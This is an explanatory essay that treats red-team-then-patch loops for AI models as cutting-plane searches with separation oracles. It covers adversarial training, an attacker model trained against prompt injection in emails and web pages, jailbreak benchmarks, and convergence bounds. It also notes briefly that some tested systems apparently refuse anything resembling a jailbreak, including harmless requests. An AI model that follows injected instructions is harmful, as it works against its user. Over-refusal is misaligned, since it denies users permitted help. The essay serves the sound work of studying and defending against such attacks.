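# Red teaming as an approximate separation oracle: when find-and-patch loops end and what they guarantee

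## Red teaming, adversarial training and search by violated constraints

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For an AI model, this means searching for inputs that make the model break a requirement its developer has set, such as not giving out dangerous instructions or not sending a user's files to a stranger. The attacker who runs the search may be a person, a program or another model. Developers usually respond to what the attacker finds with a patch, which means retraining the model or changing the safeguards around it, and then have the attacker search again. One search followed by one patch is called a round.

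Mathematicians have studied a procedure with much the same structure since about 1960. The goal is to find a point that satisfies a very long list of conditions, often too long to write down. A subroutine finds one condition that the current guess violates, and the algorithm adds it to the ones it already has and makes a new guess. There are theorems about how many rounds this procedure takes and how good its final answer is. How far they apply to red teaming depends on how closely red teaming resembles the procedure.

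### Attack, retrain, attack again

Adversarial training patches a model by training it on the attacks themselves. These attacks are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, describe adversarial training as a loop that computes adversarial examples for the current model, retrains the model on them using some update rule, and repeats.

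The standard statement of the aim comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In lightly adapted notation it fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an ordinary input and y for its correct label. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. U(x) is the attack set, which contains all the inputs that the attacker may put in place of x. In the 2017 experiments, it held every image that differed from x by no more than a small fixed amount at each pixel. In the inner maximization, the attacker picks the allowed input with the highest loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer picks the parameters that make this worst loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible.

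For a neural network, nobody can solve either problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner one by projected gradient descent. They started at a random point of U(x) and repeatedly took a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moving back into U(x) if the step had left it, until the loss levelled off. For the outer problem, they replaced the original input with the resulting one and trained as usual.

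A small worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds. A small loss under one particular attack is weaker evidence because, as Mądry and colleagues conceded, one can never be certain that the attack has found the worst input. They tested their search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated and much worse inputs might exist. The training also did not drive the loss to zero. Their best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

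That work was on image classifiers, but developers now run the same loop on language models, often with a second language model as the attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender against each other, so that each must adapt as the other changes. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a similar loop in production. GPT-Red is an attacker model that sends a prompt, observes the response and revises the prompt. OpenAI first trained it against a varied group of defender models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The attacks are mostly prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of the user. OpenAI had earlier run such a loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT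 Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas was due to close on 9 August 2026, with its browsing functions moving into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026).

The min-max formula still fits these loops, though U and L take more work to specify. Each of GPT-Red's training scenarios specifies what the attacker controls (part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email) and what counts as a successful attack. The defenders earn reward both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by doing nothing.

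### Separation oracles, strong and weak

On the optimization side, each point in n-dimensional space is a setting of n adjustable numbers, and the feasible set K contains the settings that satisfy every condition. The theory requires K to be convex, which means the straight segment between any two points of K stays inside K.

The algorithm does not need the list of conditions. It proposes a point y and calls a subroutine, whose task Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, defined as follows. Decide whether y lies in K; if it does not, find a vector c such that

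$$c^{\top}y > \max\{c^{\top}x : x \in K\}.$$

In the direction of c, y lies strictly further out than every point of K, so a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates y from K. This is the strong separation problem, and a procedure that solves it is a strong separation oracle. "Oracle" means only that the algorithm uses the answers regardless of how the procedure finds them.

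When K is given as a short list of linear inequalities, an oracle is trivial to build. It substitutes y into each inequality, and any that fails defines a boundary separating y from K. Oracles are more useful when the list is exponentially long, because checking every inequality is then impractical, but a well-designed search for a single violated one may still be quick. A red team is in a similar position, since nobody can write out all the texts that a model might receive, but searching for one that causes trouble is manageable.

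Exact answers are often too much to ask, if only because the ideal point may have irrational coordinates. Grötschel and colleagues therefore also defined a weak separation problem, which takes a tolerance ε > 0 as a further input. A weak oracle either guarantees that y lies within distance ε of K, or returns a vector c of length at least 1 such that

$$c^{\top}x \le c^{\top}y + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

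Under this guarantee, a point slightly outside K may pass, and the boundary may cut off a thin part of K itself. But the user chooses ε, and the oracle always returns a boundary for a point further than ε from K. "Weak" therefore allows small errors near the edge of K, but not a missed large violation.

Some methods use inexact oracles. *Learning a Loopy Model For Semantic Segmentation Exactly* (2013) trained an image-labelling model with a fast oracle that could miss violated constraints. Training made progress as long as the oracle kept finding violations. When it found no more, training switched to a slower, stronger method that could certify that the solution was optimal. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) replaced the exact search with a random process that can come close to exact separation in later rounds if the candidate changes gradually.

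### From one violated constraint to a search

A cutting-plane method uses an oracle's answers to search for a point in K. The version in Boyd's course slides, *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, starts with a region large enough to contain K for certain. It chooses a point in the region and queries the oracle. If the point is feasible, the search stops. Otherwise, the oracle returns a boundary, and the method discards the part of the region on the opposite side from K. The discarded part is called the cut. If nothing remains, K is empty and the search stops. Otherwise, the method chooses a new point from the remaining region and queries again.

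The conditions need not be linear for this to work. Suppose that a condition has the form f(x) ≤ 0, with f convex, and that the current point x violates it, so that f(x) > 0. Let g be the slope of f at x. A convex function never dips below its tangent, so for every other point z

$$f(z) \ge f(x) + g^{\top}(z - x).$$

Wherever the right-hand side is positive, f(z) is also positive, so z breaks the condition. The method is powerful because a violation at one point lets the search discard all of these points, a whole half-space, without testing them.

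J. E. Kelley published a cutting-plane method in 1960. Elhedhli, Goffin and Vial (2000) credit Cheney and Goldstein with proposing the idea independently. Wolfe (1961), in *Accelerating the Cutting Plane Method for Nonlinear Programming*, summarized Kelley's version as minimizing a convex function by solving a sequence of linear problems, each built from local linear approximations.

In one dimension, the method reduces to bisection. Schmidt-Thieme's *Modern Optimization Techniques* introduces bisection with a guessing game in which one player thinks of a number between 0 and 100 and answers each guess with "lower" or "higher". The same method can set the threshold of a toy safety filter, with violated constraints in place of the answers. Suppose the filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks every message that scores above a threshold t. It must block all harmful messages,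 whose lowest score is 32, and let through all harmless ones, whose highest score is 30. The feasible thresholds run from 30 up to, but not including, 32. The person setting the threshold doesn't know these two scores and can only ask an oracle for a message that the filter handles wrongly.

She tries t = 50. The oracle returns a harmful message that got through, so every threshold of 50 or more is too high and she discards the upper half. At 25 the oracle returns a harmless message that the filter blocked, which leaves the range from 25 to 50. At 37.5 another harmful message gets through. At 31.25 the oracle confirms that the filter makes no errors, and she stops after four queries. Each query at the midpoint halves the remaining interval, which Boyd describes as gaining one bit of information about where the answer lies.

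In many dimensions, no midpoint is as easy to find. The region left after a number of cuts is a many-sided solid, and computing its centre of gravity, which would be an excellent place to query, is much harder than the original problem. The ellipsoid method, which Khachiyan developed in 1979 from earlier work by Shor, avoids this computation by keeping the search region an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). It starts with a ball that contains K and queries the centre of the current ellipsoid at each step. If the centre is infeasible, a hyperplane through the centre that avoids K cuts the ellipsoid in two. The method keeps the half that contains K and encloses it in a new ellipsoid of nearly the smallest possible volume. The new ellipsoid includes some of the space just removed, but its volume is still smaller than before, and over many steps the volume shrinks exponentially. If the centre is feasible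 and the aim is to find the best feasible point, the method cuts away the half in which the objective is worse.

Grötschel and colleagues used this to prove that separation and optimization are equivalent. For any class of convex bodies, the weak separation problem can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the weak optimization problem can. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) For someone who runs a red team, the attractive half of the theorem is that an efficient way to find violations is enough to find a nearly best feasible point efficiently, however many constraints there are.

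The proof requires K to have nonzero volume. Grötschel and colleagues assumed a known ball inside K and another around it, and they showed that no algorithm can solve the weak optimization problem from an oracle's answers without knowing the inner ball.

### How the two procedures correspond

| Cutting-plane method | Red-team-then-patch loop |
|---|---|
| Candidate point | Current model |
| Constraint | The demand that the model behave acceptably on one particular input |
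| Separation oracle | Attacker |
| Cut | Patch |
| "Feasible" | "No attack found" |

The candidate corresponds almost literally to the model. A model with n parameters is a point in n-dimensional space, and the feasible set contains the parameter settings that behave acceptably on every input in the attack set. Each input corresponds just as directly to a constraint, as each message did in the filter example. The attacker corresponds less closely to the oracle. It returns an input without a boundary, so someone still has to work out which other models that input rules out.

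Convexity made that step easy, but there is no reason to expect the feasible set of a neural network to be convex. Averaging the weights of two networks that behave well may produce one that behaves badly. An exact separation oracle exists for a set if and only if the set is convex, as *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications* (2015) notes. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) nevertheless turned each adversarial example into a constraint requiring the network to score the correct label at least as high as any other. The method replaced each constraint with its tangent in the network's weights and solved the resulting convex problem for new weights. Because the tangent to a nonconvex constraint is reliable only near the current weights, the stated goal was to find weights clearly better than the initial ones, though not necessarily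 weights that satisfy every constraint.

An ordinary patch is even less like a cut, which removes a region from the search and records what it removed. Retraining moves the model from one point to another, and later retraining can return it to the region it left unless the developer keeps the old attacks and continues to enforce the constraints they exposed.

The comparison is weakest at the last pair. A strong oracle returns "feasible" only if every constraint holds, but an attacker can find nothing even when a violation exists. If the search at 37.5 had found nothing, the loop would have stopped with a filter that lets through every harmful message scoring between 32 and 37.5.

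## Writing a safety requirement so that an attack is a violated constraint

The threshold filter was easy to handle because its requirement was already precise. The filter had one adjustable number, every message had a score, and nobody disputed which messages were harmful. For a real model, someone has to specify four things before the search starts: the parameters that a patch may change, the attack set, a function that measures how badly the model breaks the requirement on a given input, and a tolerance.

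### The loop in symbols

Write θ for the parameters, U for the attack set and u for one input in it. The violation function f(θ, u) is positive when the model with parameters θ breaks the requirement on u, and zero or negative when it behaves acceptably. The whole requirement is then

$$f(\theta,u)\le 0\quad\text{for every } u\in U,$$

and the worst violation is V(θ), the largest value of f(θ, u) over U. A successful attack is then a violated constraint by definition.

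Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, studied this problem for engineering designs, where u is a misfortune, such as an antenna mounted slightly out of place. Their loop starts with the constraint for one ordinary value of u and repeats three steps:

1. Among the settings of θ that satisfy every constraint collected so far, choose the one that does best on some objective (for a model, perhaps ordinary accuracy).
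2. Search U for the u with the largest f(θ, u).
3. If that violation is within the tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the constraint for this u to the collection and return to step 1.

The new constraint removes the current θ, which violates it. It cannot remove any θ that meets the whole requirement, because such a θ satisfies every constraint. This holds for any f. If f is linear in θ, the cut has a flat boundary and the loop is Kelley's method. Otherwise the boundary may be curved.

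When f is convex in θ, a small violation remaining when the loop stops is also easy to repair. Suppose the final setting has V = 0.1, and the engineer knows a very cautious setting with V = −0.9. Moving a tenth of the way towards the cautious setting reduces V to at most 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The resulting design meets the requirement exactly, with a small loss of performance.

### The four choices for an image classifier and a chat model

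| Choice | Image classifier, small pixel changes | Chat model, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters θ | The network's weights | Weights, system prompt, filters, sampling settings |
| Attack set U | Every image in a collection, with each pixel moved by at most 8/255 of its range | Any text at all, or a part of it that the tester has marked out |
| Violation f | Highest score of a wrong label, minus the score of the correct one, plus a margin | A judge's verdict on the response, or the chance of a bad verdict |
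| Tolerance | Any number smaller than the margin | A permitted rate of bad responses |

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the 8/255 limit in the image column as an example of a simple, well-defined threat. The violation function comes from the constraints in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, which require the correct label to win by at least a small margin δ, for example 0.00001. If a network scores an altered photograph of a cat 2.0 for "cat" and 2.3 for "dog", the violation is 0.3 + δ. A tolerance smaller than δ does no harm, because a violation that small still leaves the correct label ahead.

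This requirement is still narrower than what people want. It covers only alterations of the images in the collection, and U excludes rotations. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers adopted the pixel limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", because swapping a cat for a dog is not an attack on a classifier. They call robustness within the limit necessary but not sufficient.

That reason for a limit doesn't apply to chat models. Whether "cat" is the right answer depends on the picture, but a chat model should not produce dangerous instructions whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore usually leave the attack set unbounded, which complicates adversarial training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that the trainer needs to know in advance which transformations the attacker may use. Developers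 instead train against the attacks they know, and attackers find new ones.

A tester can still define a specific U and accept that the result applies only within it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a current example. It applies known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, to 264 prompts in eleven categories of harm. The attacker controls only a single text prompt, so multi-turn conversations, images, tool use and access to the weights are out of scope. Some prompts within the scope may also need to be excluded. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful text, but Rando and colleagues doubt that this reveals a meaningful vulnerability.

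The parameters θ also need to be defined more carefully than in the image case. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) models a response as depending on the prompt and on a configuration, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature (how random the choice of words is). A loop run on one configuration tests only that configuration. If the developer later edits the system prompt, θ changes even if the weights stay the same.

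The violation function is the hardest of the four. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion the tester cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, from the judge, which stands in for it and returns 1 or 0. The requirement concerns the criterion, but the loop can only use the judge, whose errors later sections cover. Maple and colleagues narrow the gap by scoring whether a response legitimizes or enables a harm against a written standard, and by calibrating a group of automated judges against human ratings. A verdict of 0 or 1 still gives an attacker much less information than an image classifier's score gap, because a 0 could mean either a near miss or a hopeless attempt.

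A written standard still leaves some vagueness in "harmful", and experiments by Zaremba and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. Some tasks had an exact test of success. In one, text planted in a web page was meant to make the model output a particular word, and human and automated graders always agreed on whether it had. On such tasks, more reasoning usually drove the attack success rate (here the share of sampled responses) towards zero. On requests for help with wrongdoing, human raters often disagreed, for instance over whether an answer about plagiarism gave general information or usable help. The attacker kept finding phrasings that the policy did not clearly forbid, and in some settings its success rate did not fall with more reasoning. The models are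 old, but the difficulty lies in the policy, and patching θ cannot resolve a disagreement about f.

Because chat models choose their words partly at random, f also needs a rule for prompts that produce a bad response only some of the time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes the general point that evaluating robustness means comparing whole distributions of responses. Suppose a prompt produces a bad response 1% of the time. It satisfies a constraint that allows a 2% rate per attempt, but if any bad response in 100 attempts counts as a violation, it violates the constraint about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success in one attempt from success in the best of several, and a developer has to choose one of these measures before the first round of the loop.

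Setting the tolerance as an average over prompts raises a related problem, because V is a maximum. MLCommons, for example, requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses for the top grade on its general safety benchmark. On a test of 10,000 prompts, a model could give a bad response to nine of them every time and still get the top grade, but an attacker needs only one of the nine. Current systems are far above 0.1% under attack. Across the eight open-weight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, 11.08% of responses to the unmodified prompts and 18.65% of responses to the jailbreak versions were unsafe.

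Finally, the requirement has to include usefulness somewhere, as the rewards for GPT-Red's defenders did. Three of the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the plain prompts, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmless or not. Usefulness can be the objective in step 1, or it can supply constraints, so that refusing a harmless request counts as a violation, just as blocking a harmless message did for the filter. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* takes the second approach in a simple form by requiring that the loss on the original training data not rise.

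### Linear classifiers, where an attack is exactly a cut

The translation into constraints needs no approximation for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, written ⟨w, x⟩. The weights w take the place of θ. The classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, looked for an efficient way to find a linear classifier that is right on every training example x, with label y, and also on everything an attacker may put in its place:

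$$y\langle w,z\rangle>0\quad\text{for every example }(x,y)\text{ and every } z\in U(x).$$

The product is positive exactly when the score has the same sign as the label. They assumed the problem is realizable, meaning at least one w satisfies all of these constraints.

For a fixed input z, the constraint is linear in w, so the weights that satisfy it form a half-space. The robust classifiers are the weights that lie in all of these half-spaces. An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the set of robust classifiers is convex, even when infinitely many inputs are allowed. Convexity also follows directly from linearity, because if two classifiers both give z a score of the right sign, any mixture of their weights gives z the same mixture of the two scores, which also has the right sign.

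Suppose there is a single example, x = (2, 1) with label +1, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.5. The attack set is then a square centred at x. The candidate classifier w = (1, −1.5) gives x itself a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which has the correct sign.

The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the attacker lowers the score by lowering the first coordinate and raising the second. Moving both as far as the rules allow gives z = (1.5, 1.5), where the score is 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75 and the classifier is wrong. No other point of the square has a lower score, because changing a coordinate can lower the score by at most 0.5 times the size of its weight, so the lowest possible score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + 1.5) = −0.75.

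Now hold z fixed and let w vary. A robust classifier must give z a positive score, so 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ > 0, or more simply

$$w_1+w_2>0.$$

The candidate has w₁ + w₂ = −0.5, so the cut removes it, along with every other classifier on that side of the line. The cut removes no robust classifier, because all of them must classify z correctly.

One cut isn't enough to guarantee robustness. The classifier w = (−1, 3) satisfies it and scores x correctly, at −2 + 3 = 1, but the attacker can raise the first coordinate and lower the second to reach (2.5, 0.5), where the score is −2.5 + 1.5 = −1. This attack gives a second cut, 5w₁ + w₂ > 0. The classifiers that satisfy both cuts are exactly the robust ones, so these two constraints replace the infinitely many that require a correct score at each point of the square. This is because the other two corners are sums of positive multiples of the two attacks,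 and every point of the square is a mixture of its corners, so a classifier that is right on both attacks is right on the whole square. For example, w = (1, 0) satisfies both cuts, and its lowest score anywhere in the square is 1.5.

The same step works in any number of dimensions, and it is the main point of Lemma 3.8 in the paper by Montasser and colleagues. Suppose a procedure either confirms that w is right on all of U(x) or returns a z in U(x) with y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0. If it confirms this for every training example, w is robust. If it returns an attack z, then every robust classifier w′ satisfies y⟨w′, z⟩ > 0 but the candidate w does not, so the attack gives the boundary that a separation oracle has to return, which attacks in general do not.

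With a separation oracle in hand, the ellipsoid method can run the search. Montasser and colleagues put the number of queries at O(d²b), that is, at most a constant times d²b, where d is the number of weights and b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data. Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows where the d² comes from. Suppose the search starts with a ball of radius R, and the part of the feasible set inside it contains a ball of radius r. (Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier changes none of its answers, so nothing is lost by searching inside a ball.) Each cut through the centre shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2d)). The search must succeed before the ellipsoid is smaller than the ball of radius r that it has to contain. The two balls differ in volume by a factor of (R/r)^d, so the number of steps t can't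 go much beyond the point where

$$\frac{t}{2d}=d\,\ln\frac{R}{r},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t=2d^2\ln\frac{R}{r}.$$

One factor of d appears because each cut removes a smaller share of the volume in higher dimensions, and the other because volume grows as the d-th power of the radius. The bit length b replaces the logarithm because it limits how large or small the numbers can be. For 100 weights and R/r = 1,000, the formula gives about 138,000 steps, regardless of the number of possible attacks.

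### Two oracles, one for inputs and one for classifiers

It is easy to misread the result of Montasser and colleagues, because it involves two separation oracles that work in different spaces.

The perturbation oracle depends only on the attack set, not on the classifier. Given an example x and a point z, it either confirms that z is an allowed alteration of x or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and U(x) on the other. In the worked example, it returns the boundary "first coordinate at most 2.5" for z = (3, 1). The classifier oracle takes a set of weights and either confirms that the classifier is robust or returns a cut in the space of weights. Only the classifier oracle corresponds to an attacker. The perturbation oracle is closer to the rules of the exercise, which determine whether a proposed attack is within scope.

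Montasser and colleagues assume an efficient perturbation oracle and build the classifier oracle from it. To test a linear classifier w on an example x, they search for an input that is both allowed, meaning in U(x), and misclassified. U(x) can be treated as convex, because replacing it with its convex hull does not change whether w is robust. The misclassified inputs form a half-space, so the intersection of the two sets is convex and the ellipsoid method can search it. The method uses the perturbation oracle to rule out inputs outside U(x) and the score to rule out inputs that w classifies correctly. Any point it finds in the intersection is an attack. If it shows that the intersection is empty, w is robust on x.

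The complete algorithm is thus one cutting-plane search inside another. The outer search proposes classifiers, and the inner search looks for an attack on each one. For a box of allowed changes, the inner search is unnecessary because the signs of the weights give the worst attack directly. For more complicated attack sets, the inner search is needed, and the efficiency of the whole algorithm depends on it. An approximate perturbation oracle is in fact necessary, as a later section explains.

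This construction has no counterpart for chat models. Testers may have clear rules about which prompts are in scope, but those rules do little to help them find an in-scope prompt that works as an attack.

### What is lost for a neural network

Part of the linear result still holds if most of the network stays fixed. Montasser and colleagues note that their method also applies when a fixed function turns each input into a list of features for the linear classifier. Retraining only the last layer of a network is one such case. Each attack still restricts the last-layer weights to a half-space, and the robust weights still form a convex set. But finding the attacks is much harder, because the algorithm now needs a separation oracle for the set of features that an attacker can produce, and that set may have a very complicated shape.

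Once the earlier layers can change too, an attack still identifies a violated constraint, but the constraint is no longer a half-space. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a, multiplies the result by a second weight b, and answers +1 if the outcome is positive. On the input 1 with label +1, the constraint is ab > 0. It holds when both weights are positive or both are negative, so the feasible set has two separate pieces. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not.

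A developer can then keep the constraint as it stands or replace it with its tangent. The original constraint, ab > 0, removes only bad settings, as in the general argument, but it makes step 1 of the loop harder because the next candidate has to satisfy a growing collection of curved constraints. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* considers networks of up to about 180,000 parameters and treats finding the best solution at that size as infeasible.

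The tangent makes step 1 easy again, but the cut can now remove settings that satisfy the original constraint. Suppose the candidate is (1, −1), where ab = −1. Near that point ab is approximately 1 − a + b, so the linear version of the constraint is 1 − a + b > 0. This removes the candidate, but it also removes (3, 1), which satisfies the original constraint with ab = 3, because there 1 − a + b = −1. In the convex case a tangent never removes a valid setting. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* acknowledges the problem and gives no guarantee that its method converges. Its method gathers tangents at several trial settings, tries points between the original weights and each new solution, and selects among them by their performance on the attacks and on the ordinary training data.

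## How many rounds are needed when every violation is found

Suppose that whenever the current model breaks the requirement by more than the tolerance on some input in the attack set, the attacker finds such an input. This is a lot to assume for neural networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact search is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But the assumption isolates the patching side of the loop, so if the loop still takes billions of rounds, missed violations are not the cause.

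Mutapcic and Boyd proved that the loop must end if the attacker is perfect, and they gave an upper bound on the number of rounds. Their conditions are mild enough to cover many nonconvex problems, but the bound is far too high to help plan a red-teaming budget.

### Why failed candidates must lie far apart

In the three-step loop from the previous section, step 1 chooses a candidate that satisfies every constraint collected so far, step 2 searches for an attack on it, and step 3 either stops or stores the attack. The loop also stops if no setting satisfies the collected constraints, because then no model meets the requirement. Here τ is the tolerance, θₖ is the candidate in round k, and uₖ is the attack found against it. The original version takes the best available candidate and the worst attack in each round, but the proof that the loop ends works for any θₖ with f(θₖ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every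 i < k and any uₖ with f(θₖ, uₖ) > τ.

The proof needs two assumptions. All the candidate parameters θ must lie in some ball of radius R. There must also be a number G, the Lipschitz constant, such that moving θ by a distance s changes f(θ, u) by at most Gs for every attack u. A small change to the model then changes any violation only slightly.

Now compare the candidates from two rounds, k and a later round j. The attack uₖ produced a violation greater than τ on θₖ. The later candidate θⱼ had to satisfy the constraint from that attack, so its violation on uₖ is zero or less. Between the two candidates the violation therefore fell by more than τ, and

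$$\tau < f(\theta_k,u_k)-f(\theta_j,u_k)\le G\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_j\rVert .$$

So the two candidates are more than τ/G apart. This holds for every pair of failed candidates, not just consecutive ones, because the loop keeps all the old constraints.

Only so many points can keep that distance from one another inside a ball. Draw a small ball of radius τ/(2G) around each of the K failed candidates. The small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + τ/(2G). In n dimensions volume grows as the n-th power of the radius, so

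$$K\Big(\frac{\tau}{2G}\Big)^n\le\Big(R+\frac{\tau}{2G}\Big)^n,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K\le\Big(\frac{2RG}{\tau}+1\Big)^n .$$

After at most K patches, the loop either returns a model or runs out of candidates. This bound does not depend on the size of the attack set, and it holds whether or not a compliant model exists.

The bound that Mutapcic and Boyd printed is smaller, (RG/τ + 1)ⁿ. Their proof draws balls of *diameter* τ/G but computes the volume as if τ/G were the radius. The slip does not affect the conclusion that the loop ends, but a small example shows that the printed count can be too low. Let θ be a single number between −1 and 1, let the attacks u come from the same interval, and let

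$$f(\theta,u)=1-|\theta-u| .$$

Here R = G = 1, and each attack rules out every setting less than 1 away from it. With τ = 0.99, the loop starts at θ = −1. The attack u = −1 gives a violation of 1 and rules out everything below 0. The next candidate, θ = 0, fails under the attack u = 0, which leaves only θ = 1, and that fails too. The three failed candidates exceed the printed bound of 1/0.99 + 1 ≈ 2.01 but are within the corrected bound of 3.02.

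In 2025, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* applied a version of this argument to decisions under uncertain probabilities and again found that the loop ends for any positive tolerance. It measures the distance between two candidates by their outcomes instead of their settings. That distance would be more natural for neural networks, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

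### What convexity adds

The proof for the one-parameter example works even though the function is not convex in θ. Mutapcic and Boyd state that convergence does not depend on convexity. They assume convexity to make step 1 tractable. With convex constraints, a standard solver finds the best setting that satisfies all the collected attacks, or shows that none exists. Nobody has such a solver for a large neural network, so a bound on how many times step 1 must be performed is of limited use there.

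Convexity also gives the developer a better final result. If each candidate was the best available on the objective, no fully compliant model scores better than the final one, whether or not the problem is convex, because a compliant model satisfies every collected constraint and was therefore always available in step 1. The final model may still have a violation of up to τ. In the convex case, mixing in a little of a very cautious setting removes it, as in the previous section, and Mutapcic and Boyd bound how much this worsens the objective. Suppose the cautious setting from that example, with a worst violation of −0.9, scores 9 units worse than the best design for ordinary conditions. The repair then worsens the objective by at most 9/0.9 = 10 units per unit of violation, so removing a remaining violation of 0.1 gives a fully compliant design that scores at most 1 unit worse than the best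 fully compliant design.

### The size of the bound

With R = G = 1 and τ = 0.1, the printed bound is 11ⁿ rounds for n parameters, which gives 121 for two parameters and about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for ten. The corrected bound is 21ⁿ, which gives 441 and about 1.7 × 10¹³. At one attack per second, 1.7 × 10¹³ rounds would take about half a million years. For a network with billions of parameters, either bound guarantees only that the number of rounds is finite.

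Without further assumptions, no proof can bring this number down by much. The one-parameter example generalizes to n dimensions with f(θ, u) = s − ‖θ − u‖, where s is just above the tolerance of 0.1. Each attack then rules out only a small ball of radius s around the current candidate. The loop can't stop until these balls cover the whole unit ball, and since each has about 1/10ⁿ of its volume, that takes at least roughly 10ⁿ rounds. The number grows exponentially because each failure rules out only very similar models. Adding one compliant model to the example changes little if the objective ranks it and its neighbours last.

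Whether patches to real models behave like this has to be tested by experiment. Training a chat model on one attack usually changes its responses to related prompts, so an attack normally rules out more than a tiny ball, but the spacing argument doesn't account for this. The next section covers bounds on the number of mistakes a learner can make, which depend on how varied the available models are instead of on the number of parameters.

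### The ellipsoid method on a convex problem

If the feasible set is convex, an attack can rule out half of the search region instead of a small ball, so far fewer rounds are needed. The ellipsoid method takes about 2n² ln(R/r) steps (see the previous section), where R is the radius of the starting ball and r is the radius of a ball inside the feasible set. For n = 10 and R/r = 1,000, that is about 1,380 steps. *Lecture notes on the ellipsoid algorithm* uses a slightly more cautious estimate of the volume each step removes, at least 4.4% in ten dimensions, and gives 2n(n + 1) ln(R/r), or about 1,520 steps.

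A fair comparison with the spacing bound should apply both methods to the same problem. Suppose some model θ* satisfies every constraint. By the Lipschitz condition, every model within τ/G of θ* has a worst violation of at most τ. The target therefore contains a ball of radius r = τ/G, and R/r becomes RG/τ, as in Boyd's slides *Ellipsoid Method*. For the numbers above, this ratio is 10. The table also includes the centre-of-gravity method, which queries the exact centre of gravity of the remaining region.

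| Parameters n | Spacing bound, (2RG/τ + 1)ⁿ | Ellipsoid method, 2n² ln(RG/τ) | Centre of gravity, 1.51n log₂(RG/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 460 | 50 |
| 100 | about 10¹³² | 46,000 | 500 |
| 1 billion | a number with 1.3 billion digits | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 billion |

The difference comes partly from convexity and partly from where the method places its queries. Boyd explains that the next point should lie near the centre of the remaining region, so that the region shrinks considerably whatever the direction of the cut. A cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume in any number of dimensions. The cutting-set loop instead queries the setting with the best objective value in the remaining region, which tends to lie on the region's edge. For example, suppose the feasible set is a disc and the constraints are its tangent lines. After a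 few rounds the remaining region is a polygon around the disc, the setting with the best objective value is one of its corners, and the next cut removes little more than that corner.

When a developer queries the centre, the early candidates are chosen to divide the region rather than to perform well, so the developer would not want to ship any of them in the meantime. Mutapcic and Boyd describe compromises, including adding a penalty for moving far from the previous candidate and keeping the candidate some way inside the collected constraints. They report that both can reduce the number of rounds considerably.

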